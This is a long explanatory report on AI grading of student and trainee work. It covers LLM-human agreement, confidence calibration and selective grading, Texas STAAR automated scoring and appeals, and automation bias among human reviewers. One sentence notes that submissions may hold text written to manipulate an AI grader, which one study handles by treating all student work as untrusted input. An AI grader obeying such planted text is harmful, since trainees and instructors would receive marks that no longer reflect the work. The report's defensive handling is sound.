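Marking requires less judgement when answers are constrained. If the answer is 4 amperes, an ordinary program can check the trainee's number, and an LLM is needed only to read the explanation. Proofs are more open to interpretation. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with each other on the quality of a solution 87 percent of the time, but the LLM agreed with the two groups only 67 and 63 percent of the time. It often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off for missing steps that the course allowed students to skip.

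Answers that depend on earlier answers are harder to mark. On one later part of a proof, the two groups of assistants agreed 93 percent of the time, but the LLM agreed with them only 33 percent of the time. In technical training, a trainee might calculate a current of 1 ampere instead of 4, then choose the correct cable for 1 ampere. A mathematics examiner might give marks for the cable choice, while a safety assessor would not, so the mark scheme has to specify whether such answers earn marks. Hajizada and colleagues have the LLM mark linked questions together, so that it can count a mistake only once when it carries through several answers.

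Executable code is easier to mark because a test can show that a function returns the wrong value. Tests can't settle open-ended questions, such as whether a student chose a sensible model or interpreted a chart well, and these remained the main source of uncertainty in the notebook system.

A reference solution usually helps AI mark technical work. When Perš and colleagues removed the lecturer's solution, GPT-5.2's MAE rose from 7.8 to 10.2 points, and it marked 6.4 points too high on average. But in the OPRAISE study, giving models the full marking rubric helped none of them and made Gemini's marks less accurate. This is probably because a circuit solution contains facts to compare with the student's work, whereas essay rubrics often rely on words such as "good" and "excellent". The bioscience researchers suggested that LLMs may struggle to tell such words apart and might do better with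 objectively distinct descriptions for each level.

A detailed mark scheme that describes only the instructor's method may also lead the grader to penalise other valid methods. Hajizada and colleagues therefore have an LLM rewrite the criteria to accept equivalent methods, and an instructor checks the result before marking starts. An LLM can still reject an answer that the mark scheme explicitly accepts. In the study by Levine and colleagues, one mark scheme accepted a vector with either sign, but GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected the version whose sign differed from the reference answer.

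### Human markers also disagree

Human marks are an imperfect standard because examiners can disagree, and an AI grader can't match both. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research that found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory psychology courses. The best single model at Cambridge fell within that range, with a rank correlation of 0.67, while the best results at Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan were just below it, at 0.46 and 0.43. Each essay in the study had only one agreed mark, so the researchers could not measure how much examiners would have differed on the same essays.

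Human markers can disagree widely about legal reasoning. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers independently marked each of 45 solutions to German law cases. The highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by 23.9 points out of 100 on average. GPT-5.4-mini's marks were 10.8 points from the reviewers' average.

These two figures measure different things, since one is the distance between extremes and the other is the distance from an average. If the reviewers' differences follow a bell curve, a fourth reviewer would be about 13 points from the average of the other three. GPT-5.4-mini was about as close as another person would be, and perhaps slightly closer. Nagl and colleagues also formally tested whether a model could replace a reviewer. Two of six models passed on solutions written by people, with or without AI help, but five reviewers were too few to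 settle the question. Agreement was lower on solutions written by an LLM, which matters if trainees use one for coursework.

A small comparison in programming also favoured the AI grader. Two instructors and the notebook system each marked the same five students' answers to 26 questions. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.77 between the two instructors, compared with 0.84 and 0.87 between the system and each instructor. Five students are too few for a general conclusion, and the instructors had helped to build the system.

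Instructors disagree with each other, so it is unreasonable to expect AI marks to match theirs perfectly, but that does not excuse every AI error. Two instructors who disagree can discuss the script, and a second marker may catch what the first one missed. A single AI grader can repeat the same error across a whole cohort. If its marks are stable, however, it applies much the same severity to everyone, whereas a human mark may depend on which instructor marked the script.

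The benchmark must also come from similar work. Competent instructors may differ over the quality of a design report, but they should rarely differ over whether a 12-ohm lamp on a 24-volt supply draws 2 amperes. Wide disagreement among lawyers or psychologists does not excuse an AI grader's error on such a question. Course staff can find their own benchmark by having two instructors mark the same sample without seeing each other's marks or the AI's.

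### Why agreement does not establish validity

An AI grader can match human marks for the wrong reasons. If stronger trainees usually write longer lab reports, a grader that rewards length would give marks fairly close to the instructors', but only until weaker trainees learned to write more too. Corsi and colleagues cite pre-LLM research in which automated scoring engines matched human marks while rewarding essay length and sophisticated vocabulary. Submissions can also contain text written to manipulate an AI grader, so Hajizada and colleagues treat all student work as untrusted input.

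An instructor can test what an AI grader responds to by changing one thing at a time in a script. Reversing the polarity in a correct circuit should lower the mark, but correcting the spelling should not change it. If the grader fails such a test, high agreement with expert marks on last year's scripts is weak evidence that it can assess circuits, because few of those scripts may have paired good writing with a wrong circuit or poor writing with a correct one.

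The human marks may also measure the wrong thing. A written test can show whether a trainee knows the steps for isolating a motor, but not whether they will follow them on a noisy shop floor with a supervisor waiting. An AI grader that matched the instructor's marks perfectly would have the same limitation, so someone still needs to watch the trainee isolate a motor.

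## Which AI marks should go to a person for review?

A person should review the marks an AI grader is least confident about, the marks close to a pass or grade boundary, and a random sample of the rest. Low confidence is a useful signal but not enough alone. In tests published in 2026, LLMs' confidence scores only partly separated right marks from wrong ones, and reviewing only low-confidence marks would miss any mistake the grader repeats with high confidence. Most of the evidence comes from short written answers in schools and universities, including some on electronics and engineering. The largest working example is the Texas school tests, in which a scoring engine and human scorers share the scoring of millions of answers a year.

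### How selective grading works

Selective grading means accepting an LLM's high-confidence marks and sending the rest to a person. This requires a confidence score for each mark. Course staff can prompt the LLM to rate its confidence, have it mark the same answer several times and count how often the marks agree, or use the probability the LLM assigned to its mark.

A confidence score is useful only if instructors know how well it is calibrated, meaning how closely the tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated grader gives 200 marks with 90 percent confidence, about 180 of them should be right. To check calibration, instructors mark a set of their own trainees' answers without seeing the AI marks, then group the answers by the tool's confidence and compare the two sets of marks in each group.

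Suppose the grader was 95 percent confident in 60 of 100 marks and got 48 of them right, which is 80 percent. It was 70 percent confident in the other 40 and got 26 right, which is 65 percent. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points. Because the first group is larger, the weighted average is 11 points, or 0.11. Researchers call this figure the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

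Here n_b is the number of marks in group b and n is the total. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

A simple correction called temperature scaling often improves a poorly calibrated score. It divides the LLM's raw score for each possible mark by a number T before converting the scores into probabilities:

P(g) = exp(z_g ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z_h ÷ T)

In this formula, z_g is the raw score for mark g, and the sum covers every possible mark. If the LLM gives a 90 percent probability to a mark of 5 and 10 percent to a mark of 4, a T of 2 changes these to 75 and 25 percent. The grader still proposes a 5. Instructors choose the T that gives the lowest ECE on the answers they have marked. If the software doesn't show these probabilities, instructors can use the groups directly and read "95 percent" as 80 percent.

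The instructors then set the threshold, the lowest confidence at which the accepted marks still meet the course's limit on errors. A higher threshold usually means fewer wrong marks and more marking by hand. The instructors need a second set of marked answers to test the threshold, because a threshold chosen to fit the first set will probably do a little worse on new work.

The system accepts marks with confidence at or above the threshold and refers the rest to an instructor. Course staff have to repeat the check whenever the questions, the mark scheme or the model changes, because confidence may then no longer predict accuracy.

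### What the threshold lets through

In an invented example, 1,000 trainees each answer one circuit question. The AI grader's confidence reaches the threshold for accepting its mark on 600 answers, and instructors mark the other 400. If 4 percent of the accepted marks are wrong, 24 trainees receive a wrong mark that no instructor has checked.

The harm depends on where those 24 marks fall. Suppose each is wrong by one point. If the errors are spread evenly across the scale and are too high as often as too low, only about two change a result, with one trainee wrongly passing and another wrongly failing. But if all 24 are answers that deserved a 4 but received a 5, 24 trainees who should have failed will pass. If 60 of the 600 deserved to fail, the grader has passed 40 percent of them, although its overall error rate is still 4 percent.

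The second pattern is a realistic danger because AI graders tend to give weak work too many marks, as the OPRAISE study found with essays. A course that tests whether students meet a threshold needs a separate limit on wrong passes, because a limit on the average error rate does not control them.

### How much marking can a grader take over?

*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of selective grading in which the grader also learns from corrections. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open LLM, on marked short answers from school science, 25 engineering courses and a master's course in data mining. The system calculates a probability for every possible mark, rescales these probabilities and refers uncertain answers to a person. It then retrains on the corrected answers mixed with older ones, so that new material doesn't erase what it learned before.

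According to the paper's abstract, the system automatically scored 35 to 65 percent of answers across three datasets, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of at least 0.80, but the detailed results support a narrower claim.

| Answers | Share accepted | QWK of accepted marks |
|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 35.1% | 0.88 |
| Engineering, threshold of 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.67 |
| Engineering, threshold of 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.84 |
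| School science, best round | 36.1% | 0.76 |

School science never reached 0.80, and the largest share accepted at that level in the main results was 44.6 percent. Raikote and colleagues also compared thresholds on the same answers they used to measure performance, so a course that fixed its threshold in advance might do worse.

The data mining result rests on only 46 accepted answers, to questions worth 5, 8 or 10 marks. The paper's other figures imply that 21 of the accepted marks were exactly right, 20 were one mark out and five were further out. A QWK of 0.88 is therefore possible even when most marks are slightly wrong, because the measure penalises small errors lightly. Such errors may be acceptable in feedback on practice work, but not where one mark decides whether a student passes. The confidence score was still useful, as accepted marks were out by an average of 0.7, compared with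 2.2 for those referred to a person.

The system's confidence had to be calibrated separately for each subject because it was too low in data mining and too high in engineering and school science. A correction fitted to one subject would have made another worse. Rescaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.270 to 0.094 for data mining and from 0.097 to 0.046 for engineering, but made little difference for school science.

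The school science results also show why a course has to keep checking the marks it accepts. On questions the system had not seen in training, the QWK of the accepted marks fell from 0.76 to 0.41 from one round to the next, while the share accepted rose from 36 to 43 percent. An instructor who watched only how much marking was saved would have thought the system was improving.

The corrections in these experiments came from existing marks rather than from teachers marking during a course. This matters most for recalibration, which uses the answers the system has accepted. The researchers already had human marks for those answers. In a live course no one would have marked them, so instructors would have to mark some to keep the confidence score accurate. The initial training is also an obstacle for small courses, because it used about 3,700 to 5,000 marked answers per subject. A prompted LLM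 avoids that training, but its confidence still needs a local check.

### Which confidence score works best?

Two other studies compared ways of measuring confidence and reached different conclusions. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open LLMs on long chemistry answers, school science answers, and short answers about electronics and circuits. The models had to decide whether each answer met an item in the mark scheme. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the same models on school science alone, with answers marked right or wrong.

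| Source of confidence | ECE, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | ECE, Cong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM states its confidence | 0.166 | 0.051 |
| Agreement between repeated marks | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Probability of the chosen verdict | 0.235 | 0.096 |

Much of the difference probably comes from calibration. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the raw scores, while Cong and colleagues adjusted each score using human marks for a tenth of their 4,562 answers. Stated confidence is therefore a sensible choice for a course that can't calibrate. It also needs only one run of the model, compared with five for repeated marking in the first study. Once a course has marked answers to calibrate with, repeated marking may do better, but the gap in its worst confidence group was 28 percentage points, much larger than its average error.

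The probability of the verdict came last in both comparisons. Cong and colleagues explain that an LLM's verdict is already determined by the time it produces the word "correct" or "incorrect", so the probability is little help in judging whether the verdict is sound.

In deciding which marks to refer to a person, the order of the confidence scores matters more than their size. A course can adjust its threshold if every score is too high, but it can't pick out the wrong marks if they have the same scores as the right ones. In the study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, the larger models' stated confidence was higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one only about 61 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The probability the models assigned to a verdict was poorly calibrated, but it ordered the verdicts slightly better in two of the three subjects.

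A strict course can hand over only a small share of its marking to AI. When no more than 5 percent of accepted verdicts could be wrong, the best runs accepted only 11 to 20 percent of answers. On the electronics questions, the subject closest to technical training, the limit was 10 percent, and the larger models could accept about 17 percent of answers on average using stated confidence and almost none using repeated marking.

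Cong and colleagues got better results by combining the three scores with the length of the answer and a measure of ambiguity. To measure ambiguity, they grouped human-marked answers with similar wording and calculated how mixed the marks were within each group, from 0 if all were the same to 1 if half were right and half wrong. They gave each new answer the value of the group it most resembled. In an electrical course, "because of the parallel connection" might fall into a mixed group, since some trainees who write it go on to explain the current and others don't.

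When the combined score was used to refer the least certain 40 percent of answers, accuracy on the rest rose from about 70 to 90 percent. That still leaves about 60 wrong verdicts in 600 accepted answers, compared with 24 in the invented example. The leading models of October 2026 are well ahead of those in both studies and may do better, but a course would need its own marked answers to find out.

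### Confident mistakes

A confidence score can reveal errors only if it is lower when the tool is wrong. In the study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, five repeated verdicts on an answer all agreed 89.5 percent of the time, although the models were right only about 69 to 78 percent of the time. At least a tenth of all answers must therefore have received five identical wrong verdicts, even if the models were wrong every time the verdicts differed. Stated confidence and verdict probability also clustered near the top of the scale, with 86 percent of scores above 0.8.

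Repeated errors of this kind can come from the model or from the course materials. GPT-5.1, for example, chose the same wrong option in all 100 trials of a mechanics question. And if an instructor enters the current in each lamp as 1 ampere instead of 2 in the reference solution, a grader that follows it will confidently mark every right answer wrong. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't help, and a second model with the same reference solution would probably make the same mistake.

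A random sample of accepted marks can expose such errors because it doesn't depend on the tool's estimate of its own accuracy. If instructors in the invented example re-marked 60 of the 600 accepted answers, they would find two or three of the 24 wrong marks on average. This would correct few of the errors but would give an estimate of the total. If two of the mistakes look alike, the instructors can search for others like them.

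Marks near a boundary need a separate rule because a small error has the largest effect there. If all 24 errors were answers worth 4 that received a 5, an instructor who reviewed every 5 would see them all. The width of the range to review on each side of the pass mark should depend on the usual size of the grader's errors. If the total mark decides the result, the rule should apply to the total, since several small errors in the same direction can add up.

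| Why a mark goes to a person | What this can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Unclear or unusual answers | Errors the tool repeats with confidence |
| Random selection | Any common type of error | Most individual errors, and rare types |
| Closeness to the pass mark | Small errors that change a result | An answer worth 2 that receives an 8 |
| An appeal | Marks that look too low to the trainee | Marks that are too high |

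### Shared scoring in Texas

Texas uses all four routes in its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine, not a prompted LLM, has marked most written answers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine marks every answer in English, and at least a quarter of answers also go to trained people, whose marks replace the engine's.

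The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes which of 9.69 million reading and writing answers went to a person. People decided 28.2 percent of the marks. They received a random sample of about 10 percent, answers with unusual features, and answers in the lowest tenth for confidence. The contractor also refitted the engine using human marks from that spring's tests and rescored all the answers. A person marked an answer if either version of the engine had low confidence in it, so low-confidence referrals grew to about 16 percent of all answers.

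Human scorers did not see the engine's marks, so the two sets of marks are independent enough to compare. The table shows how often the engine and the human scorers gave exactly the same mark to short answers.

| | Two people | Engine and final human mark |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The confidence score picked out answers on which the engine did worse. Many of these answers were harder to mark, since people also agreed with each other less often on them. The engine's higher figure in the random sample doesn't prove that it marks better than a person. The final mark was a steadier standard than one reader's mark because an expert settled it when two readers disagreed.

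Some referrals were more useful than others. Human markers gave a zero to 97 to 100 percent of answers made up largely of words missing from the engine's training data, and the agency's report raises the possibility of no longer referring them. Essays with unusual engine scores, however, received the full range of human marks.

Some essays got an automatic zero without human scoring, including those that were blank, shorter than nine words or mostly copied from the question paper. These made up about 10 percent of all essays, and the random sample didn't include them. A similar rule would be risky in technical training, because a seven-word fault report such as "Fuse F2 blown, replaced, 24 volts restored" may be complete.

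The omission also matters to a 2024 dispute over zeros. NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system* reports that between 45 and 50 percent of Dallas students, depending on their grade, received zeros. The agency denied that the engine was responsible and pointed to a new rubric, which gave zero to any off-topic answer, however well written. The engine and human scorers gave similar average marks to the answers they both scored in the random sample, which partly supports the agency but can't show whether the automatic zeros were fair.

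### Why appeals give no error rate

Texas school districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. In spring 2026 they made 64,489 such requests for reading tests, KSAT and the Texas Tribune reported from agency data. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) gives earlier totals of 21,620 in 2025 and 2,758 in 2024. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had originally assigned 58 percent of the scores that were raised, and people had assigned 42 percent.

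Of the marks that later rose, the engine had given 58 percent and people 42 percent. People marked only 28 percent of answers, if the division of work was the same as in 2024, but these figures can't show which was more likely to be wrong. People received the low-confidence answers, on which even two human scorers often disagreed. The comparison would also require knowing how many of the 64,489 requests concerned marks from each source.

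The requests were also selective. A district pays $50 for each rescored test if the score doesn't rise, so it has a reason to send only promising cases. Results varied widely between districts. In Somerset, three of four requests led to higher scores, while in Northside, three of 60 tests moved up a performance level. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City had 144 changes from 597 requests, and North East sent none because it expected no benefit. These figures reflect how each district chose its cases as much as they reflect the original marking.

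About 21 percent of all rescore requests succeeded in 2026. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported 28 percent a year earlier, while reviews were still under way. The marking may have improved, but districts that tripled their requests probably also submitted weaker cases.

Reviews in Texas could raise a score but not lower it, so they gave no information about marks that were too high. The rule also means that ordinary disagreement between readers can raise scores. In the 2024 random sample, two people gave different marks for one part of an essay in roughly 26 to 40 percent of cases. If the second reader gave the higher mark in half of those cases, 13 to 20 percent of rescored essays would go up on that part alone, even if nobody had made a clear mistake. Some of the 13,300 raised scores probably resulted from this kind of disagreement.

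Appeals can still correct serious errors for individuals. In 2025 one Dallas high school submitted 59 tests for rescoring, and 22 received higher scores. Seven students moved from a fail to a pass, which spared some of them a remedial English class. A technical course needs an appeal route for the same reason, but a low number of appeals isn't evidence that its marks are right. A trainee who wrongly passed has no reason to appeal, and one who wrongly failed may not know enough to recognise the error.

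### The agency's defence

Agency officials said in 2025 that they remained confident in the scoring and emphasised that raised scores were a tiny share of all tests, the Longview News-Journal reported. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the rise in requests in 2026 to greater awareness among districts. Scores changed for fewer than 0.5 percent of the open-ended answers on that year's reading tests. That figure includes a vast number of answers that nobody asked to have rescored, so, like the 21 percent, it is not an error rate. The random sample is much better evidence for the agency's case, because it includes answers that the engine marked with confidence and that no district questioned.

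The defence also rests on cost and speed. Agency spokesperson Jake Kobersky told the Texas Tribune that scoring every essay by hand would require four to five times as many scorers, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. These are good reasons to let machines do some of the scoring, but they don't settle how much people should do. Rachel White, an education researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, considers the rise in requests a sign of distrust, whether a person or a machine gave the original mark.

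State officials also rightly distinguish the engine from generative AI such as ChatGPT, but their reason, that the engine doesn't learn from one answer to the next, is weak. A prompted LLM doesn't normally retrain itself between answers either. The engine differs because it has been fitted to human marks for the exact question and tested against human scorers on thousands of answers. The Texas agreement rates therefore don't show how well an LLM with a short prompt would mark a maintenance test. The way Texas divides the work is easier to transfer.

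### Finding errors before anyone appeals

Routine review found more marks that were too low in Texas in 2026 than appeals did. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit after subject experts checked answers consisting of a number, word or phrase. The changes affected 1.7 percent of more than 1.6 million exams. The scoring engine had marked none of these answers. The errors occurred because fixed rules did not cover every acceptable answer, and the agency gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" instead of "first".

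The same thing can happen in a circuit test if the answer key accepts "2 A" but not "2 amps". An instructor can find such errors by reading a list of the distinct answers that the system rejected. This takes much less time than reading every script, and it lets the instructor correct the mark for every trainee who gave the same answer, including those who would never have appealed.

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has also automatically had essays rescored when a student is within one point of the next performance level. The agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a state law, House Bill 8, requires this for certain tests from the 2027–28 school year, and that the agency started early. In Northside, the automatic process affected 23 percent of reading tests in grades 3 to 8, so even a one-point band can create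 a lot of work.

Because this process covers everyone in a defined group, its results are more informative than those of appeals. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports*, districts receive the original and new mark for each essay, so they can see how often a second review changed the mark. But wherever the band ends, the students just outside it become the obvious candidates for appeal. One district official said that students one point away were already covered, so the district had submitted those two points away.

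The Texas band covers students just below a boundary, which suits a system in which low marks can hold back students and schools. A course that certifies electricians or aircraft technicians also has to worry about trainees just above the boundary. If it used the Texas rule with a pass mark of 5, an instructor would review every 4 and might pass some trainees who deserved it, but the 24 trainees with an undeserved 5 would still get their certificates.

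## Do human reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch?

Reviewers catch some of a tool's errors, miss others, and sometimes replace a right judgement with a wrong one. In a 2026 experiment, pathology staff replaced a correct judgement with an AI tool's wrong one in about 7 percent of assessments. In another, Greek teachers reviewed a mark that was three points too high or too low, and their own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points out on average. Review can add errors if the tool is accurate enough. There is little direct evidence on marking, and none of these experiments took place in technical training.

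### Measuring automation bias and anchoring

A wrong final mark doesn't prove that the tool misled the reviewer, who might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore record a person's judgement before and after they see the tool's suggestion. To measure automation bias, researchers count the correct judgements that people abandon for wrong advice. They also count the mistakes that good advice leads people to correct.

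Anchoring is a matter of degree, and a common measure of it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

I is the person's initial judgement, A is the advice and F is the final judgement. Suppose an instructor would give a lab report 4 out of 10, the AI grader proposes 8, and the instructor settles on 6. The instructor has moved two of the four marks towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The formula gives no result when the initial judgement equals the advice.

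Giving the tool's mark a high weight can be reasonable. If the tool is as accurate as the instructor and makes different mistakes, moving halfway toward its mark will usually improve the instructor's. But if the report deserved a 4 and the pass mark is 5, the same compromise passes a trainee who should have failed.

### Pathologists before and after advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both effects in 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Some genetic tests need at least 25 percent, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. The task resembles marking in that a skilled person gives a number and a cut-off determines what happens next.

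Each participant judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged the same images with the AI tool's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The tool was a working cell detector that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The tool reduced error on average. The typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. At the 25 percent line, however, the advice did more harm than good. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, participants crossed the line to agree with the tool, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right judgement in 38.

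The 38 cases are about 7 percent of all 560 judgements, and Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6 to 11 percent. This error was impossible in many of the 560, because the tool was right or the person was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among the cases where the person was right at first and the tool's advice was wrong.

The 7 percent figure may also be too high. Nobody judged the images a second time without the tool, and a person who estimates 26 percent one day may well estimate 24 percent two weeks later. Some of the 38 changes, and some of the 29 corrections, would probably have happened anyway.

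Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it may have made them larger.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgements abandoned for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those judgements | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average weight of advice (adjusted to stay between 0 and 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The difference in size is based on 19 judgements in each column, and these varied widely. The increase in the weight of advice is more reliable because it is based on nearly all the assisted judgements and was statistically significant.

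Participants could partly tell good advice from bad, but bad advice still influenced them. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the tool's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. More experienced participants relied on the tool less. Participants who felt more confident while using the tool relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that they checked its output independently.

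The 7 percent figure can't predict how often an instructor will accept a wrong mark. An instructor can find a mistake in a circuit calculation by following it line by line, whereas a pathologist has no time to count every cell. On the other hand, the pathologists had already judged each image once, while a reviewer often sees the tool's mark before reading the work. Instructors' time pressure also comes from the number of scripts they have to mark rather than a time limit on each one.

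### Teachers who review a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest experiment on marking, which tested whether teachers treat a wrong mark differently when they believe it came from AI. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

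In the harsh version, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points when it came from AI. Goulas and colleagues report a 22 percent larger gap under the AI label, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

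A course that certifies people should worry more about how much of the error remained under either label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair mark. When the lenient 5 came from a colleague, teachers were still 1.93 points out on average, although the student had got four of the five answers wrong and checking the mark only required adding up ticks.

The lenient error may have survived for reasons unrelated to the suggestion. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, notes that the paper doesn't test the difference between the two versions, and that teachers tended to mark upwards in both, which brings a mark closer to 8 but takes it further from 2. Every group saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show what teachers would have given without one. The researchers also excluded vocational schools, and no real student's result depended on the answer.

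Teachers who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred most to harsh AI marks. A college might well choose such people to supervise a new AI grader. The finding doesn't contradict the pathology result, since someone can be confident with technology but have little experience of marking.

Not every study finds that people defer too much to AI. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers in the Puget Sound area of the United States edited the AI feedback and clarified its grades before using them. They valued the tool's comments even when they doubted its marks. However, these teachers had volunteered. The study also describes how they worked but doesn't establish what share of the errors they caught.

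Reviewers can also give a tool's output too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists underweighted AI predictions and did not perform better on average with them. The radiologists also treated the predictions as if they were independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can correct such mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI than to a person with AI advice. For marking, this would favour selective grading over asking an instructor to approve every mark.

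Experiments have not yet established how marks differ when examiners see the AI's mark first, see it later or never see it. Two registered experiments address part of this question. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* randomly assigns teachers to receive no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short explanation. *Teacher Biases and AI* compares teachers working without AI to teachers using a trained or untrained version of it. Both include a group without AI, which the Greek experiment lacked.

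### Does review leave fewer errors?

A reviewer improves the results only if they correct more marks than they spoil. In a hypothetical example, an AI grader gives 1,000 marks, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of these but changes 19 of the 950 right marks to wrong ones. That leaves 20 original errors and 19 new ones, so the total falls only from 50 to 39 even though the reviewer caught 30 errors.

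The same calculation works for any course:

errors after review = E × (1 − c) + (N − E) × s

N is the number of marks, E is the number that were wrong before review, c is the share of wrong marks the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right marks the reviewer makes wrong. In the example, c is 60 percent and s is 2 percent. The table shows the effect of the same reviewer on graders of different quality.

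| Wrong marks before review, out of 1,000 | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong marks after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 20 | 12 | about 20 | about 28 |

This reviewer makes the results worse once the grader gives fewer than about 32 wrong marks in 1,000, because the reviewer then wrongly changes more correct marks than they fix wrong ones. A course that buys a better grader and keeps the same review could lose part of the improvement. In practice, c and s may also change, because people tend to watch a reliable tool less closely.

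The number of changes a reviewer makes is not enough to judge the review. The reviewer in the example changed 49 marks, but could have done so by correcting 10 and spoiling 39. To find out which changes were right, an independent examiner has to re-mark the changed scripts without knowing either earlier mark. If 30 changes were right and 19 were wrong, the review removed a net 11 errors. The course needs both the AI's mark and the final mark for this check, so the software must not overwrite the AI's mark.

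Re-marking the changed scripts shows whether review helped, but not how many errors remain. To estimate that, the examiner must also check a sample of the 951 unchanged marks, 20 of which are wrong. A sample of 100 would contain only about two wrong marks, so a small course would have to combine samples from several terms to get a useful estimate.

Wrong passes can rise even when the total number of errors falls. Suppose the 50 errors were 20 wrong passes and 30 wrong fails. The reviewer corrects 5 of the wrong passes and 25 of the wrong fails, but 12 of the 19 spoiled marks become wrong passes. The total falls from 50 to 39, while wrong passes rise from 20 to 27. A reviewer who tends to mark upwards, as many of the Greek teachers did, could have this effect.

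### Do reviewers lose their own standard?

The calculation assumes the reviewer's skill stays constant, but it may decline if a tool takes over most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and an AI tool can highlight suspected growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced such a tool. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards.

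The study was observational, so it can't establish that using AI caused the fall. The review points out that the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could also explain it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, likewise advises caution but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

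| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results in the last period differed significantly from those in the first. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the tool but kept no clear benefit afterwards, though three of them performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last period. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allowed for a fall from 28 percent to about 23, or a rise to about 31. The trial therefore weakens the case for a large loss but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

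Training with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures. The retrospective study covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily have affected the result.

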